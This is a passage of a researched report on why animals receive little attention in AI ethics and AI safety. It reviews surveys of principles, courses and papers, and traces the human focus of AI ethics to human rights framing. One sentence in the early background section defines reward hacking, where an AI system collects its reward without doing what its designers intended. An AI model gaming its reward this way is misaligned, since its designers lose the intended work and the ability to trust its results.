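# Why concern for animals has stayed marginal in AI ethics and AI safety

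## What does it mean to say that animals are marginal in AI ethics and AI safety?

AI ethics is the study of the moral questions raised by building and using artificial intelligence, such as whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly or who is responsible for a machine's mistake. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones. Researchers in both fields have written almost entirely about effects on people, although AI systems also affect animals in farm sheds, on roads and in laboratories. In this report, "animals" means all animals other than humans, considered as individuals.

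### Two fields that rarely meet

AI ethics grew out of older research on how algorithms affect society, and it gained momentum when systems already in use began to do visible harm. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) lists fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability as the principles on which the field's researchers converged. Most work called AI ethics appears at two conferences, AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) and FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency), both founded in 2018.

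AI safety has different origins, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than humans could be catastrophic for humanity. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into a technical agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system collects its reward without doing what its designers intended. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that its newest work often comes out as preprints and blog posts.

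Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems act on intended goals or values. Researchers disagree about what that involves. Bo and colleagues describe it as making systems behave in line with human intentions. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates several uses of the word. In the plainest, a system is aligned if it does what we want. Researchers in AI ethics tend to ask first whose values and interests the goal represents. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers see alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers see it as a problem of justice.

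People in AI ethics and AI safety come from many professional backgrounds. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through a conference that draws on both fields. Thirty-two did technical work, 26 studied AI together with the people and institutions around it, 25 worked on governance and 10 on questions about what ought to be done. About 71% worked in academia, and more than nine in ten lived in North America or Europe. The sample isn't random, but it gives an idea of the mix. AI companies and governments play a larger part in safety. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the research agenda in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They came from leading AI developers, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. Their priorities include cyberattacks, biological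 and chemical weapons, child sexual abuse material and loss of control over AI systems.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom collaborate or engage with each other's work. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score about 3,500 papers for how far they engaged with the other field, and the model put 95.4% in the category "disengagement". The first study leaves out preprints, where much safety work appears, and the second depends on a model's judgement, but their findings agree. Concern for animals may therefore be marginal in the two fields for different reasons, and an argument that succeeds in one may never reach the other.

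### Who counts, and for whose sake

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. Most arguments for taking animals seriously go from sentience to moral patienthood: a creature that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, and that interest counts whether or not any human cares about the creature.

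Nobody can observe another being's pain directly, so researchers work from indirect evidence. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes the "marker method", in which researchers look for behavioural and anatomical signs of conscious processing and form an estimate despite continuing disagreement about animal consciousness. The evidence for pain in vertebrates is strong because their nervous systems resemble ours, they react to injury much as we do, and painkillers weaken the reaction. Octopuses also show clear signs of sensitivity to pain. Some countries have found the evidence for crabs and lobsters persuasive enough to cover them in animal welfare law. Whether insects feel pain is still an open question.

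Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. For example, it is speciesist to think that the same pain matters less in a hen just because she is a hen. But a person who thinks a human's death is worse than a hen's because the human loses plans and friendships that the hen never had is comparing different interests, and needn't be a speciesist.

Anthropocentrism is a claim about value, and it comes in two strengths. In the account of Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropocentrism and Environmental Wellbeing in AI Ethics Standards*, strong anthropocentrists hold that only humans have value for their own sake. Moderate anthropocentrists grant some such value to other beings and hold that humans have more of it. On both views human wellbeing wins when it conflicts with that of other beings. Even the strong view doesn't permit everything,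 though. Kant thought that animals exist only as means and still objected to needless harm, because he thought it bore on our duties to other people. (The policy phrase "human-centred AI" has several meanings, and some of them only rank people above machines or profit.)

Critics of anthropocentrism disagree about what should replace it. Sentiocentrists extend equal consideration to all sentient animals, biocentrists find value in every living thing, and ecocentrists look to the whole community of animals, plants and land. These views can conflict sharply, for example over killing possums in New Zealand. Possums are a protected native animal in Australia, but they are feral in New Zealand, where many people consider them harmful to forests. The company Aeronavics has worked on a fully autonomous drone that would find possums and drop poison to kill them.

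Someone concerned with the forest will judge the drone by whether the trees recover, while someone concerned with the individual possum will ask how the poison kills, how long the animal takes to die, which other animals might eat the bait, and whether anyone needed to kill it at all. A person who cares about both may decide that the killing is justified, but will at least have considered the possum's suffering. A possum can suffer just as much in New Zealand as in Australia, where the law protects it. This distinction matters for claims that AI ethics neglects animals, because work in the field does address sustainability, and AI is used in wildlife conservation. A text can discuss both at length without addressing what happens to any individual animal.

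### Three routes from AI to animals

Philosophers who want AI ethics to include animals sort the effects by how a system comes to touch an animal's life:

- Some systems act on animals by design. In chicken houses, AI systems take in data about the birds and their surroundings and then change those surroundings. The more advanced farm systems track body temperature, weight, sounds and growth, and can prescribe a treatment, extra feed or killing. (The possum drone belongs here too.)
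- Some systems meet animals by accident. A self-driving car will sooner or later have an animal in front of it. By 2022 some carmakers' systems could recognise dogs, cats or large animals such as moose, but there was little sign that designers had tried to protect smaller wild ones. Estimates of the birds that vehicles kill on US roads each year, nearly all of them with a human at the wheel, run from 89 million to 340 million.
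- Some systems affect animals without ever meeting them. Software that predicts whether a new chemical is toxic can take the place of a test on live animals. Laboratories in the European Union were using about 850,000 animals a year for toxicity testing in the late 2010s.

These routes could help or harm animals. The toxicity software would spare animals, and a self-driving car with good cameras and fast brakes could hit fewer of them than a human driver does. Farm systems could do either. A system that spots a sick bird early may save her days of suffering. Critics reply that producers in a competitive market will use the closer monitoring to crowd more birds into the same shed, and that cheaper production will prolong factory farming. This prediction is based on the industry's economics and may well be right, but it isn't an observed result.

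### How many animals are at stake

Farming makes the scale so large. Philosophers who argued in 2022 for including animals in AI ethics relied on two figures for factory farming: more than 70 billion mammals and birds a year, and nearly 100 billion fish. Both figures have since risen, and both need careful interpretation.

The figure for land animals came from an earlier edition of Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Fish are harder to count because governments report them by the tonne. Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, combined the tonnage with estimates of fish weight at slaughter to estimate that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019. Fishcount, which Mood belongs to, has extended the series and added crustaceans.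 Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, used a similar method for wild-caught fish.

| Animals killed | Estimate per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land animals slaughtered for food | 87.9 billion | 2024 | Faunalytics |
| Farmed fish | 133 billion (range 86–181 billion) | 2022 | Fishcount |
| Farmed crustaceans | 630 billion (range 310–950 billion) | 2022 | Fishcount |
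| Wild-caught fish | 1.1–2.2 trillion | average, 2000–2019 | Mood and Brooke |

The increase from 70 to 88 billion land animals exaggerates the growth, because until 2024 Faunalytics counted only cows, chickens, pigs and sheep. The total now includes every species in the UN data, including 4.2 billion ducks. It still omits some deaths, such as those of male chicks that the egg industry kills (Our World in Data, *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*).

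The 2022 figure is also mislabelled, since it covers all slaughter and not just factory farms. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) cites an estimate from the Sentience Institute, a research group, that 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms, with a warning that the global data are poor. That share of the 2024 total is about 65 billion. The true number is probably higher, because the 74% describes the animals alive at a given moment. Chickens are the most likely to live on intensive farms and most of them die within two months, so they make up more of a year's deaths than of the animals alive on any one day. "More than 70 billion" may therefore be about right for factory farms today. For fish, "nearly 100 billion" was low but within the range of the newer estimates.

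A bigger gap in the argument is that all these figures cover animals that people farm or catch, and none measures how many live or die under an AI system. The philosophers filled this gap with a forecast that AI could become standard in factory farming within a decade or two and would then affect tens of billions of vertebrates a year. The figures therefore indicate how many animals AI could affect, but not how many it already does.

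A person can find the silence about animals odd without believing that animals and humans are equals. Suppose a moderate anthropocentrist counts the suffering of a farmed land animal at a thousandth of similar suffering in a human. The suffering of 88 billion animals would then count as much as that of 88 million people. The thousandth is only an illustration, and the argument holds at much steeper discounts. A strong anthropocentrist would find the silence puzzling only where harm to animals also leads to harm to people. A moderate one could reply that animal welfare scientists are already dealing with the problem, or that the risk of human extinction is so grave that AI safety researchers should work on little else. These seem like decent reasons to give animals a small share of attention, but weaker reasons to give them almost none.

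### Three senses of "marginal"

When people call animals marginal in these fields, they may mean that the papers, courses and statements of principle don't mention animals as individuals. Anyone can check this by reading and counting. Animals are no longer completely absent. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) lists several benchmarks, or standard tests, of how language models handle animal welfare. One scores answers to questions about animal harm, another rates the quality of a model's moral reasoning, and a third showed that leading models recognise speciesist statements but rarely condemn them. Complaints of neglect continue, however. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) argues that fairness frameworks focus overwhelmingly on human categories such as race, gender and nationality, and that safety frameworks put human welfare first. It cites earlier work for each claim but includes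 no count of its own.

Animals can also be marginal when texts mention them but the mention has no practical effect. A declaration might include a promise to respect "all sentient beings" while no developer has to run a test, publish a result or change a product because of it. Detecting this requires looking at requirements, budgets and decisions as well as counting words. Similarly, a benchmark can exist without any company using it before a release. The benchmarks above also test only what a model writes, which may differ from what it does when it has tools and a task to carry out.

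Animals may also be marginal in the sense that only outsiders discuss them. On this reading, animal advocates and a few sympathetic academics write about AI and animals, while the people who run the laboratories, edit the journals and set the research agendas neither answer nor cite them. This version is the hardest to test because it depends on who counts as an insider. In AI ethics, publication at AIES or FAccT is a rough criterion. AI safety has no comparable criterion, and a blog post may come from someone central to the field or someone barely connected to it.

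The following sections use all three senses of "marginal", because an explanation that fits one may not fit another. For example, a shortage of grants could explain why few insiders take up the subject, but it would hardly explain why an organisation that has written "sentient beings" into its principles does nothing about them.

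## How little attention have animals received, and how was it measured?

Two pairs of researchers have measured how much of the AI ethics literature discusses nonhumans. Andrea Owe and Seth Baum published their survey in 2021. Peter Singer, the philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), and Yip Fai Tse published theirs in 2022 and updated their figures in 2023. Both pairs found very little discussion, but their percentages aren't directly comparable because Owe and Baum counted attention to anything nonhuman, while Singer and Tse looked for attention to animals.

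### The first papers

Some computer scientists were thinking about animals before AI ethics became a field. In 2011 Clara Mancini published a manifesto for animal-computer interaction, the study of how animals and computing technology affect each other. She wanted researchers to treat both human and nonhuman participants as individuals who deserve consideration. Singer and Tse later found no other organised group working on the overlap between AI ethics and animal ethics.

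Within AI ethics itself, the early papers make a short list:

- Oliver Bendel wrote about driver-assistance systems and animals in 2014, and in 2018 he asked how to build machines that are friendly to animals.
- Soenke Ziesche (2021) asked how alignment could take in the interests of animals as well as those of people.
- Owe and Baum (2021), in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, set out to document how far the field considers nonhumans and to argue that it should do so more.
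- Leonie Bossert and Thilo Hagendorff (2021) gave an overview of the roles animals play in AI research and applications, with an ethical assessment.
- Singer and Tse (2022) argued from case studies of farms, cars and drones that AI ethics should cover animals because animals can suffer.

Hagendorff and Bossert then wrote *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) with Singer and Tse. They knew of only five papers in AI ethics that took animals into account and argued for widening the field. In 2023, Coghlan and Parker's *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI* still listed only seven papers as the main exceptions to the neglect, two of them by Bendel.

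The people who counted these papers had also written several of them. In their 2022 paper, Singer and Tse thanked all the other authors on the list except Bendel for comments. The counts could still be right, and anyone can check them by rereading the documents. But people with a stake in the answer decided what counted as being about animals, and writers who want to introduce a new subject have some reason to conclude that little has been written about it. Singer and Tse believed they were the first to argue for the general principle that animals belong in AI ethics because of their capacity to suffer. Owe and Baum had already argued that nonhumans such as animals merit direct moral consideration in AI ethics, so whether Singer and Tse were first depends on how narrowly one reads the principle.

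### What Owe and Baum counted

Owe and Baum asked whether people working on AI gave nonhumans "moral consideration", meaning that they actively valued nonhumans for their own sake. According to Owe's summary of the paper (2021), people can fail to do this by denying that nonhumans have such value or just by neglecting to recognise it. "Nonhumans" covers animals, the natural environment and AI systems themselves. Owe and Baum deliberately took no position on which of these deserve consideration, or on how to balance them against people.

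Owe and Baum mostly reread existing collections of material. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena had gathered 84 sets of AI ethics principles for a 2019 survey, and Baum had catalogued 45 projects working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. Owe and Baum added two essay collections from 2020, the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* and the anthology *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the research group that Baum directs, they found no attention to nonhumans in 76 of the 84 sets of principles, 40 of the 45 AGI projects, 38 of the 44 handbook chapters and 13 of the 17 anthology chapters.

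This leaves 8 sets of principles (9.5%), 5 projects (11%), 6 handbook chapters (14%) and 4 anthology chapters (24%) that gave nonhumans some attention. Animals fared worst in the two books, even though the books have the highest percentages. Of their 61 chapters, ten had something on nonhumans, but none had a dedicated treatment of animals. The only nonhumans to get dedicated attention in either book were AI systems, in discussions of whether machines could have moral status.

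Rigley and colleagues describe the survey as a qualitative review, so someone had to judge each text, and some are ambiguous. A company that promises "sustainability", for example, may value forests for their own sake or for the timber they provide people. The Montréal Declaration is easier to judge because its principles state that AI must allow "the well-being of all sentient beings" to grow. Owe holds it up as an example for others to follow. For the AGI projects, the survey drew mainly on data about their stated goals. These can be very short, and leaving animals out of a short mission statement is weaker evidence of inattention than leaving them out of a 44-chapter handbook.

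### What Singer and Tse counted

To find courses, Singer and Tse started from a public spreadsheet of technology ethics syllabuses and added Google and Baidu searches in English and Chinese. They kept a course only if they could see the lecture slides or an outline of each class, and they dropped computer ethics courses that didn't cover AI. No Chinese course had materials available. Of the 71 courses left, only one mentioned animals, in connection with wildlife preservation, and none dealt with the welfare of individual animals.

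None of the 71 courses covered animals, but some courses outside the sample might. Even if the sample were random, finding none would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as about one course in 24 covering them. The sample wasn't random because it included only courses with published materials, and teachers who publish their materials may differ from those who don't. A course outline would also omit a brief discussion, such as ten minutes on self-driving cars and animals.

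Singer and Tse also read 68 statements on AI ethics from governments, companies, institutions and non-governmental organisations. The vast majority appealed to something like "benefits to humanity". Two mentioned effects on "sentient beings", which Singer and Tse took to include animals. About a fifth either gave humans a central place among sentient beings or implied that only humans matter. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) cites this survey as evidence that people engaged in AI ethics ignore speciesism.

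For their third count, Singer and Tse reviewed "hundreds" of papers and found only four that dealt in a general way with AI's impact on animals and its ethical implications, namely Bendel's 2018 paper and the three from 2021. Their search included work labelled machine ethics, computer ethics, AI alignment or AI governance. They left out the many technical papers on using AI on animals, for example to run a pig farm, because those papers don't discuss the ethics.

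### Why the 2023 figures don't match

In a 2023 slide presentation, *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, Singer and Tse reported new counts. They found discussion of animals in none of the 77 courses they had now reviewed, seven of the more than 200 papers and books, and one of the 72 statements.

The number of statements that qualified fell from two out of 68 to one out of 72. Adding documents can't reduce the number that qualify, so Singer and Tse must have changed either the test or the collection. Most likely they made the test stricter. In 2022 a statement qualified by mentioning "sentient beings", but the column in the slides is headed "Discussion about animals?". The one statement that passed is a set of guidelines that the Serbian government issued in March 2023, so it can't be one of the two counted in 2022. It defines ethics as covering behaviour that affects "animals that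 may feel pain, suffering, fear and stress", as well as people and ecosystems. The original two presumably dropped out because "sentient beings" includes animals without naming them. The "no" for all 77 courses also fits a stricter test, since the wildlife course (if it was still in the collection) wasn't about animals as individuals.

The number of papers, by contrast, rose from four to seven. The 2023 collection covered books as well as papers, and AI in general as well as AI ethics and alignment. The slides don't list the seven papers, but Singer and Tse's own 2022 paper and *Speciesist bias in AI* are likely additions.

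| Survey | Material | Number read | What qualified | Number that qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owe and Baum, 2021 | Sets of principles | 84 | Any attention to nonhumans | 8 (9.5%) |
| | AGI projects | 45 | Same | 5 (11%) |
| | Handbook chapters | 44 | Same | 6 (14%) |
| | Anthology chapters | 17 | Same | 4 (24%) |
| Singer and Tse, 2022 | Courses | 71 | Welfare of individual animals | 0 |
| | Statements | 68 | Mention of "sentient beings" | 2 (2.9%) |
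| Singer and Tse, 2023 | Courses | 77 | Discussion about animals | 0 |
| | Papers and books | Over 200 | Same | 7 (under 3.5%) |
| | Statements | 72 | Same | 1 (1.4%) |

The table's figures of 9.5%, 2.9% and 1.4% come from different tests, so they don't show that attention fell. Owe and Baum's eight could include a set of principles that values ecosystems, or the machines themselves, without considering individual animals. One of their examples of good practice is AI for Earth, a Microsoft programme that supports biodiversity conservation. Singer and Tse, by contrast, didn't count the course on wildlife preservation. The Montréal Declaration's wording would satisfy Owe and Baum's test and Singer and Tse's 2022 test, but probably not the one in the slides. With so few documents, some of the gap between 9.5% and 2.9% may also be due to chance.

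Some people who cite these figures confuse them. *I Spent 167 Hours Mapping the AIxAnimals Ecosystem*, a 2026 review of the subject, mistakenly credits Owe and Baum with a survey of 77 courses, over 200 papers and 73 statements. Owe and Baum surveyed no courses, and the numbers come from Singer and Tse's later work, which covered 72 statements rather than 73.

### What the counts miss

The collections were incomplete even when they were new. Rigley and colleagues, who reviewed 146 AI ethics guidelines themselves, mention an inventory that listed 167 in May 2022, so Singer and Tse had read well under half as many as existed. Most of the documents come from AI ethics. The AGI projects are the closest thing to a count for AI safety, and Singer and Tse included alignment papers in their search but didn't report them separately. The claim that AI safety neglects animals therefore rests on much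 less counting than the same claim about AI ethics.

People who write a statement that doesn't mention animals may have decided against including them, or may never have thought of them. In Singer and Tse's figures, roughly 14 of the 68 statements put humans first or implied that only humans matter, and two included other sentient beings. The remaining 50 or so seem neither to exclude nor include animals. Owe and Baum have called the field's human focus mainly an oversight. These 50 statements are consistent with that but don't establish it, because people who take it for granted that animals don't matter would also see no need to say so.

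A yes-or-no count also ignores where a mention appears. In 2018 a European Union expert group published draft ethics guidelines that named harm to animals in the section on avoiding harm. The final 2019 version replaced this with a phrase about "all living beings", but its checklist includes a question about whether developers considered risks "to the environment or to animals". A count of principles would show animals as dropped from the final version, even though developers who work through the checklist have to answer a question about them, which is more than most principles require.

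The most obvious limitation of this evidence now is its age, and there is little newer evidence. According to the 2026 review that mixed up the earlier figures, Coghlan, Parker and Lederman (2026) examined a more recent set of AI ethics guidelines and found that they virtually never mention animals. This would be the first real update since 2023, but the review is not very reliable. Its author had an AI tool assess most of the 96 sources and checked 16 of them by hand. *AI and animal welfare*, a policy case study from New Zealand, adds that the International AI Safety Report 2025, the OECD's AI principles and an international standard for managing AI all leave out animal welfare. Its author holds a post in an animal rights party and chose the documents, so this is a spot check. In at least one recent exception, the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI includes risks to "non-human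 welfare" in its discussion of systemic risks.

Singer and Tse's 2022 count of papers is certainly out of date. The University of Melbourne's *AI, Technology and Animals* lists one research group's publications, which for 2024 to 2026 include a paper on how AI could help animals, one on animal privacy, a chapter on AI law and two papers on alignment and guidelines. That is more than Singer and Tse found in the whole field. But the field has also grown. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 70 papers at the FAccT conference in 2020 and 206 in 2025, so papers on animals would have had to nearly triple over those years to keep the same share.

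*Whose Safety?* is about race, but it would be a good model for measuring attention to animals. It collected the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten venues between 2020 and 2025, then measured how many engaged with race or named Black communities, and whether the papers described harm in the language of safety or of ethics. Its results can be compared across years and venues, unlike those of either animal survey. A smaller version could use the collection of papers and the code that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have already released. Half of the papers in that collection are on AI safety.

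There seems to be no published count, on this scale, of papers that consider animals. Searching for the word "animal" wouldn't be enough, since it might turn up in a paper that tests an image classifier on pictures of cats and be missing from a paper on "all sentient beings". Someone would need to read the papers that contain the word and some that don't. Even so, it looks like a few weeks' work, and it would replace a figure that people have been repeating since 2022.

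### Machines get more attention than animals do

When writers on AI ethics consider anything other than people, they mostly consider machines. This was true of the ten book chapters in Owe and Baum's survey. Singer and Tse call the welfare of conscious machines "so far merely hypothetical", but found that people mention it far more often than the welfare of animals. They gave no figure for this.

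*The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviewed the literature on whether machines deserve moral consideration. It found 82 items from philosophy or ethics, which made up 28% of the total, so the whole collection was a little over 290. It described academic interest in the question as growing exponentially. A year later, Singer and Tse found four papers on animals, a ratio of about seventy to one. The comparison is unfair, because Harris and Anthis drew on many disciplines and Singer and Tse applied a narrow test. But even a tenth of the items on machines would be about seven times the number on animals.

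Researchers in AI ethics have spent years on whether a robot can be wronged, which they would have no reason to do if they thought that only humans matter for their own sake. This is a problem for the view that the field neglects animals because it cares only about humans. In 2023 Sebo and Long argued in *AI and Ethics*, the journal that had carried both animal surveys, that humans will owe moral consideration to some AI systems by 2030. Their first premise is that humans have a duty to extend moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and their second is that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. The first premise applies to animals too, and a hen satisfies it far more easily than a chatbot does. Sebo clearly thinks that animals matter morally, since he had co-written an essay in 2021 against farming insects.

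A focus on humans may still explain some of the neglect of animals. A chapter on the moral status of AI may conclude that machines have none, so a count of attention will overstate concern for machines. The people who write policy also often don't write philosophy. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had a language model classify more than 950 AI governance documents by the risks they cover. The welfare and rights of AI systems were among the least covered. The researchers chose the model after comparing five models with human reviewers on only six documents, so the ranking is preliminary. If it holds up, a focus on humans may be a reasonable explanation for the silence about animals in laws and official guidelines. It is a weaker explanation for academic ethics, where people have been willing to look beyond humans but have mostly passed over animals.

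AI ethicists may pay more attention to the moral status of machines than to that of animals because machines are their field's subject. Whether an AI system can be a moral patient comes up naturally in AI ethics, while whether a hen can be one belongs to animal ethics, which has its own journals and specialists. This probably explains a good deal, and it fits Harris and Anthis's review, in which the journal with the most items was *Ethics and Information Technology*. But what an AI system does to hens is also a question about AI, and AI ethicists routinely study what AI does to job applicants and workers without regarding that as another field's business. The division between fields therefore can't explain why they treat hens differently unless one also assumes, in some form, that hens matter less.

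The appeal of novelty may also help explain why animals have received little attention. Singer published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, and a philosopher who wants to say something original about moral status may find machines more promising than animals. The effects of AI on animals were also a new topic in 2020, and almost nobody had written about them, but perhaps the topic looked less original than it was. Singer and Tse's core argument is that animals matter and AI affects them, so AI ethics should care about them. If that is right, it's important, but a philosopher may feel that little is left to discover once someone has said it.

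Also, nobody currently has to change what they eat or close a business because a future AI system might suffer, whereas concern for chickens threatens a large industry and most people's diets. I expect this difference to matter, but neither survey tested it.

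## Did AI ethics inherit its human focus from human rights?

AI ethics may have left animals out for historical reasons. Several of the people who wrote its early principles worked for bodies that protect human rights, so they wrote about humans. "Human-centred" then became the usual label for good AI, and later writers adopted both the label and its scope. If so, animals were left out because writers started from a moral vocabulary that covers only people, and this didn't require anyone to decide that animals don't matter.

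This explanation looks about half right. Human rights shaped some of the most influential texts, but many texts that have little to do with rights also leave out animals, and a few rights-based texts include them.

### How the inheritance would work

The clearest example is the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI published for comment in December 2018. The group derived its principles from the fundamental rights in the EU treaties and the EU Charter. For example, it started from respect for human dignity, derived the principle that people should make their own choices, and from that derived informed consent. It held that people have dignity "by virtue of being human", so every later step was also about humans, and the group would have needed a separate argument to include animals.

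Human rights organisations were writing their own AI principles at the time. Amnesty International, Access Now and several partners launched the Toronto Declaration in May 2018 to apply existing human rights standards to machine learning (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018, *Toronto Declaration aims to put human rights front & centre*). They were mainly worried about discrimination against marginalised groups.

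The label spread quickly. In April 2019 the European Commission used it in the title of an official document, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*. Rigley and colleagues found "human-centric" or something close to it in texts from the OECD, Singapore's data protection commission, IBM and the telecoms companies Telefónica and Telia. Some organisations used the term because they wanted AI to benefit people or follow human values, some because they took a human rights perspective, and some because they hoped to win consumers' trust.

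Writers also borrowed directly from each other. The High-Level Expert Group took its five ethical principles from AI4People, a project that had merged the principles in six earlier documents. Four of the five came from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's choices and be fair. One of the six documents was the 2017 version of the Montréal Declaration, which called for AI to promote the wellbeing of all sentient creatures. AI4People's merged principle on doing good mentions wellbeing, dignity and the planet, but not sentient creatures.

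The expert group praised this convergence because it preserves most of what earlier groups had proposed. But merging lists also tends to remove whatever only one group proposed, which in this case was the concern for animals. This may be the most convincing part of the explanation, and it doesn't depend on human rights, since merging six lists written by engineers or vets could have removed that concern in the same way.

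### How many texts rely on human rights?

If human rights explain why AI principles leave out animals, most of those principles should at least mention human rights. *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 survey from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, found that 23 of 36 documents referred to human rights, but only five used them as their overall framework. A 2020 report for the Council of Europe reviewed non-binding AI documents and found that nearly half neither recommended promoting human rights nor warned against violating them.

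Documents that ignore animals are much more common than documents that promote human rights. Owe and Baum found that 76 of 84 sets of principles gave no attention to anything nonhuman. Suppose the share of these sets that promote human rights was the same as in the Council of Europe report. The assumption most favourable to the human rights explanation is that all eight exceptions were among the sets that don't promote human rights. Even then, roughly four in five of those sets would have ignored nonhumans, so something else must be keeping animals out of a large share of these documents.

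Some people at the time thought AI ethics had too little to do with human rights. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, Saslow and Lorenz (2019) urged policymakers to shift the debate from ethical principles to human rights. They thought this would bring more accountability and clearer obligations for states and companies. They would have had less reason to argue for this shift if AI ethics had already been a branch of human rights.

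The human focus also has older sources. Rigley and colleagues trace it to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Asimov published the laws in a 1942 story, six years before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A draft of European civil law rules on robotics told designers, producers and operators to follow Asimov's laws. A later review called it "wrong" to cite fiction as law, but its own first principle was still to protect humans from robots.

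Fiction, medical ethics and human rights all put humans first, as do most people, so it's hard to say how much human rights contributed to the human focus of AI ethics. Someone who drew only on Asimov's robot stories and a medical ethics textbook would probably have written principles about humans too.

### What the review of 146 standards found

Rigley and colleagues examined how "human-centred" texts treat everything that isn't human. They combined two existing collections of AI ethics standards and removed duplicates, informal blog posts, deleted documents and foreign-language texts, which left 146 standards from 2011 to 2021. Governments issued 30% of them and private companies 27%. For each standard, they recorded whether it used "human-centred" or an equivalent phrase, whether it showed concern for humans or nonhumans anywhere, and whether either concern appeared in its core principles.

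| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for humans anywhere | 100% | All 146 standards |
| Concern for nonhumans anywhere | 26% | All 146 standards |
| Explicitly human-centred | 27% | All 146 standards |
| Core principle on humans | 69% | The 71% of standards with core principles |
| Core principle that includes nonhumans | 20% | The 71% of standards with core principles |

(In their discussion Rigley and colleagues apply the 69% to all the standards. That can't be right, because nearly every standard with core principles would then have one about humans, and even among the human-centred standards the share was just under 80%.)

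The figures for nonhumans overstate the concern for animals, perhaps by a lot, because "nonhumans" includes the environment and the criteria were generous. One text that met them is an industry guide to self-driving cars that treats landscapes and environmental conditions as things the car has to handle.

Rigley and colleagues conclude that "human-centred" in AI ethics matches anthropocentrism in moral philosophy. Human-centred standards were more likely than the others to have a core principle about humans and less likely to have one that covers nonhumans. None had a core principle solely about nonhumans. Between 2016 and 2020, the years with the most documents, use of the label tended to rise when attention to nonhumans fell. They argue that most of the human-centred standards fit the strong view that only humans matter for their own sake.

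The numbers are small, however. Rigley and colleagues list 22 human-centred standards with a relevant core principle, and all 22 cover humans. Their percentages imply that this is 22 out of about 28 human-centred standards with core principles (79%), compared with about 50 out of 76 among the other standards (66%). With groups this small, the gap could easily be due to chance. The trend from 2016 to 2020 covers only five years.

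These counts also don't establish strong anthropocentrism. OP Financial Group, one of the 22, is a Finnish bank. A bank that promises only to treat people well hasn't claimed that nothing else matters, any more than a hospital does by publishing a patient charter. The review shows that organisations can adopt the label without thinking about animals, but not what they would say about animals if asked.

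One finding by Rigley and colleagues counts against the human rights explanation. Governments and professional associations used the label least and mentioned nonhumans most, while private companies were among its heaviest users and mentioned nonhumans least. If human rights mandates were the main cause, one would expect nearly the reverse, since governments answer for human rights under international law. Length may explain some of the difference, because a national AI strategy can run to a hundred pages and a company's principles often fit on one.

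### Above machines and profit, or above animals?

Many people who call AI "human-centred" mean that technology should serve people rather than itself or its owners' profits, and are not thinking about animals. Rigley and colleagues acknowledge this reading, noting that the label can refer to keeping humans in control, explaining decisions, or helping workers instead of replacing them. None of these uses implies that humans matter more than animals.

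Several of the texts support this reading. In its 2018 glossary, the High-Level Expert Group defined human-centric AI as AI developed to increase people's wellbeing and not for its own sake. The group also pointed to the "primacy of the human being" in the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 human rights treaty on biology and medicine. There, primacy means that a person's interests and welfare come before the sole interest of society or science. The principle protects patients and research subjects from doctors and scientists who might use them for some larger purpose.

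OpenAI's charter is a similar case. Rigley and colleagues counted it as human-centred, apparently because OpenAI accepts a primary fiduciary duty to humanity. Immediately after stating this duty, OpenAI discusses the money it will need and the conflicts of interest that might arise among its employees and stakeholders. The duty to humanity is meant to limit what those employees and stakeholders can gain.

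Other phrases rank humans above everything else, even if the writers had only machines and markets in mind. The expert group also wrote that in the EU "the human being enjoys a unique status of primacy" in civil, political, economic and social life. A Danish set of data ethics principles aims for solutions that benefit "first and foremost humans".

The more charitable reading, that "human-centred" meant putting people above profit, is probably right about most authors' intentions, but those intentions make less difference to the outcome. If a company designs a system for a chicken shed and asks only whether it serves the farmer, the workers and the people who eat the chickens, the birds get no consideration, whatever the company meant by "human-centred". The charitable reading does suggest an easier remedy, because a writer who meant "above profit" can add animals without giving anything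 up, while a convinced anthropocentrist would first have to change their mind about what matters.

### One text from draft to law

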